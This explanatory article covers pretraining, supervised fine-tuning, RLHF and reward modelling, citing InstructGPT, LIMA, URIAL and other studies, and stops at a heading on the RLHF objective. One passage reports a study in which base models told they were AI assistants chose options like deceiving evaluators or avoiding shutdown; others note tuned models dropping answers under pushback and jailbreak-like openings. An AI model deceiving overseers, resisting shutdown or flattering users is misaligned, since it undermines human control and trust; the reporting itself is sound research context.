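# Why pretrained language models are trained with RLHF, and what problem Direct Preference Optimization was designed to solve

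## What does a pretrained language model do, and why is it a poor assistant?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods for turning a language model into an assistant. Both use comparisons in which people, or increasingly other models, mark the better of two answers to a prompt. In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, on those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error training methods, to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO, which a group based mainly at Stanford University introduced in 2023, has the same goal but uses one supervised loss and no separate reward model.

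Each method starts from a model that already writes fluently and holds a great deal of information, but is a poor assistant because of how it was trained. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining consists entirely of predicting the next piece of a text, trillions of times.

### Tokens, probabilities and policies

The pieces are called tokens, and each may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Developers fix the vocabulary, or list of possible tokens, in advance, usually with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds tokens based on how often chunks of text occur. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Barolo also explains that language models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few numbered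 tokens rather than as individual letters.

Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce writing, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. Pretraining uses existing text, so the correct next token is already known. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole corpus. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF, puts the corpus at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and documents. No term in the loss depends on whether the text is true, useful or polite.

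A whole response gets its probability from the same machinery. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

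If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. The sum is easier to handle because the product becomes extremely small for long responses. A good answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of around $10^{-29}$. Such a number is hard to interpret alone, so it is more useful to compare the probabilities of two responses, or the probabilities two models assign to the same response.

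The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits this definition. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the response so far as the situation and the next token as the action, which is then added to the end to form the new situation. We can also treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, which is more convenient when people judge whole answers. The network is the same either way, but calling it a policy shifts the focus from how well it predicts text, which pretraining measured, to how good its responses are.

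### What a base model writes

Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if continuing a list of office-holders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, responded as if to a question: it also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

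A base model may reply to a question with more questions. On the web, "What is the capital of Australia?" often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) also attributes this behavior to lists of questions in the training data. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, observed the same habit along with others, such as repeating the question, adding background to it, or giving a rambling and unhelpful answer. Some continuations are stranger. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a base model prompted with an angry insult produced an enthusiastic notice for a new track by a New Zealand band.

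Suppose a beginner asks why a Python loop skips items when it deletes from the list it is looping over. Pages that open with a question like this are mostly forum threads, where the next post might be a correct explanation, a fix that only partly works, a request to see the full code, or someone asking whether the problem ever got solved. A base model gives each of these a probability that roughly matches how often it follows such questions in the training data. If the model produces the partial fix, it is still working as trained, because that was a plausible next post.

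### Why likely text differs from helpful text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, argues that pretrained models make poor assistants because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". It also argues that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what a user intends.

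*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) opens with two examples of things a model should know about but not reproduce. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code it should draw on the good programming in its training data, which may be rare. Similarly, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

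In the second case, suppose that half the documents in the corpus answer a question with the myth and half with the truth, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which answer comes next. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that answer. A model that gives the truth 0.9 and the myth 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. The more truthful model is therefore worse by the standard of pretraining, and training will move it back towards even odds. More data of the same kind won't help, because a better predictor would only match the split more closely. Deleting the myths and buggy code from the corpus is also unattractive, because a model trained without common errors would presumably be worse at spotting them.

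However, a model's predictions depend on context. Half of all people may believe the myth, but far fewer than half of the texts that open like an encyclopedia article will repeat it, and a good predictor takes the opening into account. So a base model might give the true answer nearly every time in one setting and half the time in another. The argument shows only that pretraining leaves a model's behaviour dependent on what the prompt happens to resemble, not that a base model is incapable of behaving well.

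### Missing ability and unreliable ability

A model may give a wrong or useless answer because it lacks the ability, so that no good response has any appreciable probability, or because it can produce good responses but doesn't do so often enough. Repeated sampling is a rough way to tell which. Liu and colleagues drew eight responses per problem from several base models and checked whether any was correct, since reinforcement learning needs at least some right answers to reward. Every model they tested produced enough right answers to train on.

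The most striking recent evidence for the second condition comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They split the probability of a response into two factors, the chance of its opening tokens $c$ and the chance of the continuation $y$ given that opening:

$$\pi_\theta(c, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c).$$

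Then they supplied the opening themselves and had the base model write the rest, with no change to its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute, the opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by the word "Okay". Those two tokens raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. That training had raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the two models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text, so most of the measured gain came from making this opening more likely.

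In Olmo's later training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a portion of this data and retrained the model. With "Chicken" as the forced opening, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The opening word works as a label for a type of document, and the model continues with that type.

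Some training may do more than elicit abilities a model already has. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models in their data experiments had been trained on many reasoning traces that begin the same way. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on base models raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, by 10 to 30 percentage points, and calls this strong evidence that training does more than re-rank existing responses. But the strength of that evidence depends on k, because with few samples pass@k also rises when training only makes rare good answers more common. Unreliable elicitation is still the more natural explanation for a base model's ordinary failings as an assistant, such as answering a question with a question, since the web contains many examples of clear, courteous help.

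### Can a prompt do the job instead?

If a pretrained model can already behave like a good assistant, a well-chosen prompt might be enough to bring that behaviour out, and training would be an expensive way to do the same thing. This is the main objection to training, and early experiments supported it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues prompted a base model with 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The model carried on in that character. They also saw significant limits to prompting, because a prompt may do no more than interpolate between things already in the training data.

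Lin and colleagues prompted base models with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing a general description of a good assistant and three carefully styled question-and-answer examples. GPT models graded the responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for the version Meta trained with RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the 4.47 of its RLHF-trained version.

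They also checked where the trained model's choices differ from the base model's. They took a response from the trained model and looked at how the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated near the start of the response and on words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry". This is good evidence that the knowledge in an answer comes from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the later training does little, because the base model was always continuing the trained model's own text. A few words at the start can determine what kind of document follows, as the "Okay" experiments later showed.

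Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the prompt on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, and it worked less well. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores an answer and then the answer to a follow-up question, out of 10.

| Model family | Base model with URIAL: first answer / follow-up | Fine-tuned version: first answer / follow-up |
|---|---|---|
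| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

The prompted base model scores higher than the fine-tuned model on first answers only for the first two families, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in the original study. For the stronger models it scores at least a point lower, and on follow-up questions it scores lower in every family. Part of the gap on follow-up questions arises because the prompt's examples all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues wrote two-turn examples, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned model's 7.73. Adding more examples helped until the prompt had somewhere between 10 and 30, after which the gains levelled off.

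They also found that the base model's performance depended on how its tokens were sampled. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored a respectable 6.61 on first answers, without any examples in its prompt, when it always took the most likely token and had a penalty on repetition. Its answers got much worse with more random sampling, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well under every setting. Fine-tuning had improved the policy, which is the whole distribution over responses, whereas a base model may have one good response among many mediocre ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that human raters also preferred the trained InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

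### Base models that have already read chatbots

All of those tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and the meaning of "base model" has changed since. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a phase that uses a smaller, more selective body of text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, follows common usage and counts this phase as part of pretraining, so a model that has just finished mid-training is still called a base model. The mid-training text may closely resemble an assistant's writing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute, describes a 100-billion-token mid-training mix that is about 6% instruction data, including examples from the fine-tuning set of the earlier Tülu 3 assistant, and about 8% reasoning traces. In a comparison at equal length, the mix with these two kinds of data beat the mix without them on every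 group of base-model benchmarks. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further, rewriting ordinary pretraining documents as instructions with answers to produce a corpus of about 300 billion tokens.

The effects are clear in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding prompt and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure" base model. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers a similar explanation, citing Qwen's technical report on the use of question-answer pairs written by earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models. Neither group could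 retrain Qwen to test this explanation.

Even so, such a model has learned certain formats rather than a general habit of helping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when Liu and colleagues posed the bare question, but 0.0% when they wrapped it in a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given the special markers that set off turns in a chat. When the Olmo team put such markers into the mid-training data, the base model scattered them through its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer find the answer. The team took the markers out of the mid-training data and added them only during fine-tuning.

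When a prompt calls up a character, the model also draws on whatever its training data implies about that character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) locates a direction in a tuned model's internal activity that corresponds to its assistant persona. Pushing a base model along that direction made it write as various helpful human types, which suggests that the later assistant is largely built from them. If so, its behavior depends heavily on what other characters appear in the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two courses of action, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned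 course 45% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so that figure mostly indicates the lack of any firm tendency. Given the same prompt, a model whose pretraining text also included about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well picked the misaligned course only 9% of the time.

Relying on a prompt looks weakest when it comes to safety. Wang and colleagues tried their openings on requests that a model ought to refuse. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 0.2% of them when it began with the full stop, the line breaks and "Okay", but to 42.4% when it began with "Okay" in slightly different punctuation and spacing. An opening that apologised made the model refuse harmless requests as well. The model was evidently able to refuse harmful requests, but whether it did so could depend on a detail as small as a line break, which makes it too unreliable for a public service.

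Post-training also has drawbacks, and developers can choose the wrong behaviour to train for. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predict human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, so a researcher who wants to simulate people may prefer the base model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that base models mostly keep their answer when a user pushes back without giving a reason, while tuned models abandon theirs more often.

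### From base model to assistant

The usual route from raw text to assistant has three stages. Pretraining, with or without a mid-training phase, supplies the language, the knowledge and most of the skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and go on training with the same next-token loss, now summed over the tokens of the response $y^\star$ that they want the model to imitate:

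$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}).$$

The training data changes here. Every example now pairs a request with a good response, so an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question.

The third stage is preference training, which includes RLHF and DPO. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). RLHF uses the pairs to fit a reward model and then optimises the policy against it, classically with an algorithm called PPO, while DPO trains the policy on the pairs directly. An SFT example only provides a response to imitate, whereas a preference pair also includes one that the model should become less likely to give.

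## Why is imitating good answers not enough?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a base model a great deal with little compute. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations took about 0.13% of the compute used to pretrain it. A few thousand examples can be enough to make the model answer questions instead of writing more questions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, without receiving a reward.

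It isn't obvious why a further stage is needed. Goldberg (2023) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* being puzzled for a while about why reinforcement learning should beat learning from demonstrations. Researchers have offered several answers, some better supported than others.

### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

Lambert's example is poetry, where most people can tell which of two poems is better but few can write a masterpiece. If a model learns by imitation, the people writing the examples set the standard. Learning from comparisons can in principle take the model beyond that standard, because a labeller can pick the better of two answers that they could not have written themselves.

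Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models on summaries written by the people who posted, then used about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries for RLHF. Labellers preferred an RLHF model's summary to the original poster's 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They also gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from a larger RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

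The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of this advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. The human standard was also fairly low, since Reddit users summarising their own posts are not professional editors. The bigger weakness is that the comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised model. Their experiment shows that a model can surpass the people it first imitated, but not whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them carefully.

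### What the imitation loss leaves out

Suppose $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a demonstrator, picked at random, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The average SFT loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. The other term is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution of human answers, including the weak ones, as with the myths in pretraining text.

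The loss also doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. *The Post-Training Frontier*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Sharma, uses the example "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". If the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that word is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "adventure", which would be acceptable, or to "musical", which would be false. Stiennon and colleagues make the same criticism about summaries, where the loss can penalize an invented fact no more heavily than a different choice of synonym.

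*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the closely related criticism that SFT gives no explicit feedback on worse answers. Raising the probability of a good answer lowers the total probability of all other answers, because probabilities must sum to one. But the data doesn't identify which answers most need to become less likely, and training on a good answer can even make a similar bad one more likely. A preference pair that rejects "musical" marks it as something to make less likely.

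In practice, a model's answers can improve even when its loss does not. The InstructGPT team's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning their loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. The team trained for 16 passes anyway because the extra training improved human ratings.

Imitation also causes a problem in long answers. During SFT the model always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike the demonstrations. Training on the model's own samples includes such text.

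None of this necessarily requires reinforcement learning. Developers can throw out weak demonstrations. They can also use rejection sampling, which means sampling several answers from the model, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the best with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert notes that the training of both Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 included this method. But somebody or something still has to judge the answers, so these arguments support using judgements more strongly than they support any particular way of training on them.

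### Facts the model does not know

Another argument is that imitation can teach a model to hallucinate, or fluently state things that are false. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness", reported by The Decoder. Suppose a labeller writes a biography of a minor composer and includes a year of birth that the base model never learned. The model can reduce its loss by memorising that year or by getting better at producing plausible years. If it gets better at producing plausible years, it will do so for other composers too. The labeller can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. If they write "I'm not sure" about a fact it has learned, they teach it to give that answer instead of the fact. In preference training, people judge the model's own answers, so they can prefer an admission of ignorance to a wrong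 year.

Later experiments confirm that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models hallucinate more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The model learned those examples slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model knew before fine-tuning peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

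They also tested Schulman's explanation against a rival one, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes as names. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should cause it. But with a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. This is strong evidence that similar facts interfere with each other.

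However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Schulman's argument also covers questions whose answers the model never learned, and the evidence on those is more favorable to his argument. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) questioned a base model repeatedly to estimate which claims in an SFT dataset it had already learned. They then built training sets with the same number of refusals but different shares of already learned claims, and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

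| Known claims among the factual claims in the training answers | Refusals, out of 500 | Claims that a fact-checker supported, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers were limited to known claims learned to refuse often. This is roughly what Schulman's account predicts. However, this model also gave the fewest correct claims in total.

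Becker and colleagues also tested the public versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant after each stage of training. The share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On a broader set of 500 topics, accuracy barely changed. When the group trained the same base model on its own SFT data, rewritten to remove unknown claims, the model scored 47.3% on biographies without any preference training. So later stages can reduce the problem Schulman described, but better SFT data can also address a good part of it.

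### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, made the full sequence of stages standard. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team used these demonstrations for SFT. The contractors also ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt in another set of about 33,000, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human answers or rankings. The policy responded to them, the reward model scored the responses, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used the scores to adjust the policy. The team trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion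 parameters this way.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

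Those comparisons measure SFT and RLHF together. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model isolates the effect of RLHF. The gain is large, but the SFT model was also trained with far less human input, and nobody tested whether contractors could have matched it by writing more demonstrations instead of ranking answers. More data alone would not have been enough. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. Those collections contain a lot of classification and short question answering, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted brainstorming and open-ended writing.

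RLHF also lowered the model's scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage, and on French-to-English translation. The team called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so that the policy kept training on next-token prediction over general text while it learned to score well. This made all the drops smaller, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored lower on the other three. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the SFT model worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

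Some faults may have come from the labellers' judgements. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, and the team suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and "preferred" here means preferred by a small group of contractors following OpenAI's instructions.

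### Could better imitation be enough?

The best-known case for SFT alone is LIMA, a model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, filtering for quality, and wrote or edited the other 250. People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

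Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use when talking to users. Their other experiments show how much the choice of examples matters. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without making the prompts more varied helped very little.

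LIMA is good evidence that imitating a small number of carefully chosen answers can work well, but much weaker evidence against preference training. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. DaVinci003 came from a different base model, and the study didn't test whether preference training would improve LIMA. LIMA also responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent after training on 13 safety examples.

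Developers can now collect demonstrations from a stronger model instead of from people, which undermines the argument that good answers are hard to write. But the stronger model has usually had preference training or reinforcement learning, in which case a model trained on its answers imitates the results of that training without going through it.

Much of the recent debate is about generalisation, and most of it concerns training with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks, such as comparison with a known answer, rather than on human preferences. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled the changes, while SFT models tended to memorise their training data. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examined the internal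 features of such models and found that SFT quickly adds specialised ones, whereas reinforcement learning mostly preserves those of the base model.

The contrast may be largely due to how researchers set up the comparison. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some earlier studies trained SFT models only briefly, or on answers without long written reasoning.

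Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and testing it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, especially when the answers came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. But reinforcement learning had used eight sampled answers per problem, and SFT matched it when given the same number, about 138,000 in all. SFT did better still when 90% of those answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

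So SFT can match reinforcement learning, but here it did so largely by copying a model that reinforcement learning had produced. Part of the gap in general reasoning probably comes from models giving answers in a form that the grading program can't read. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would achieve.

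### Why SFT still comes first

Skipping the demonstrations and applying preference training directly to a base model is difficult, because preference training works on answers that some model has already produced. Suppose a base model gives a usable answer 1% of the time. A labeller who sees four samples has about a 4% chance of finding a usable one, and will mostly be ranking rambling answers against each other. If SFT raises the rate to 50%, the chance rises to 94%, and the labeller can compare answers on accuracy or tone. Reinforcement learning also needs some good samples to reward. For InstructGPT, most of the responses that labellers ranked came from SFT models.

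The SFT model also serves as the reference model, the frozen copy from which the policy should not drift too far. Stiennon and colleagues say that penalising drift keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. A base model would be a poor reference model because the penalty would push the policy back towards continuing web pages.

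Experience mostly supports doing SFT before preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes this order as common practice, used for stability and performance. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that DPO without SFT often failed to beat SFT alone on larger models. Even *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* found SFT useful before RL, because it stabilised the model's output format.

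SFT doesn't always have to come before reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues successfully applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B without an SFT stage. But Qwen2.5 base models already answer bare questions, so the model had probably learned some of what SFT teaches during pretraining.

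## How does RLHF train a model with a reward model and PPO?

RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as performing a backflip. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. So they showed people pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and used its scores to train the system. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and teaching it a new behaviour such as the backflip took about an hour of human time.

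Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They trained it to continue passages from books in a more positive or more descriptive style, using 5,000 human comparisons for each. People preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The summarisation models of 2020 and InstructGPT were trained with the same main steps.

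### Collecting the comparisons

Developers take a prompt, sample two or more responses to it, usually from the SFT model, and ask a labeller which is best. They could ask for a numerical score instead, but Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to score consistently. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Ranking several responses at once saves reading time. Ranking four responses gives six preference pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Each response appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

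### From comparisons to scores

A label records only which response won, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

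$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and −1. B beats A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and beats C with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. Adding 100 to all three rewards would change neither probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

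The reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to give high probability to the choices that labellers made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

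If the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected one 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore changes the scores most when the rejected response scores higher or the two are close, and changes them little when the chosen response is already well ahead. If labellers pick B over A 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when B scores about 1 point above A, so the size of the gap reflects how consistently people prefer one answer.

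The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human judgement. It places all answers on one scale, so it can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the labellers want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted gap between them is about zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. The model also implies that labellers almost never choose wrongly when the gap is large, but people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

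Even so, the resulting scores predict human choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another, and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarisation reward models responded to meaning as well as style. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

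### The objective

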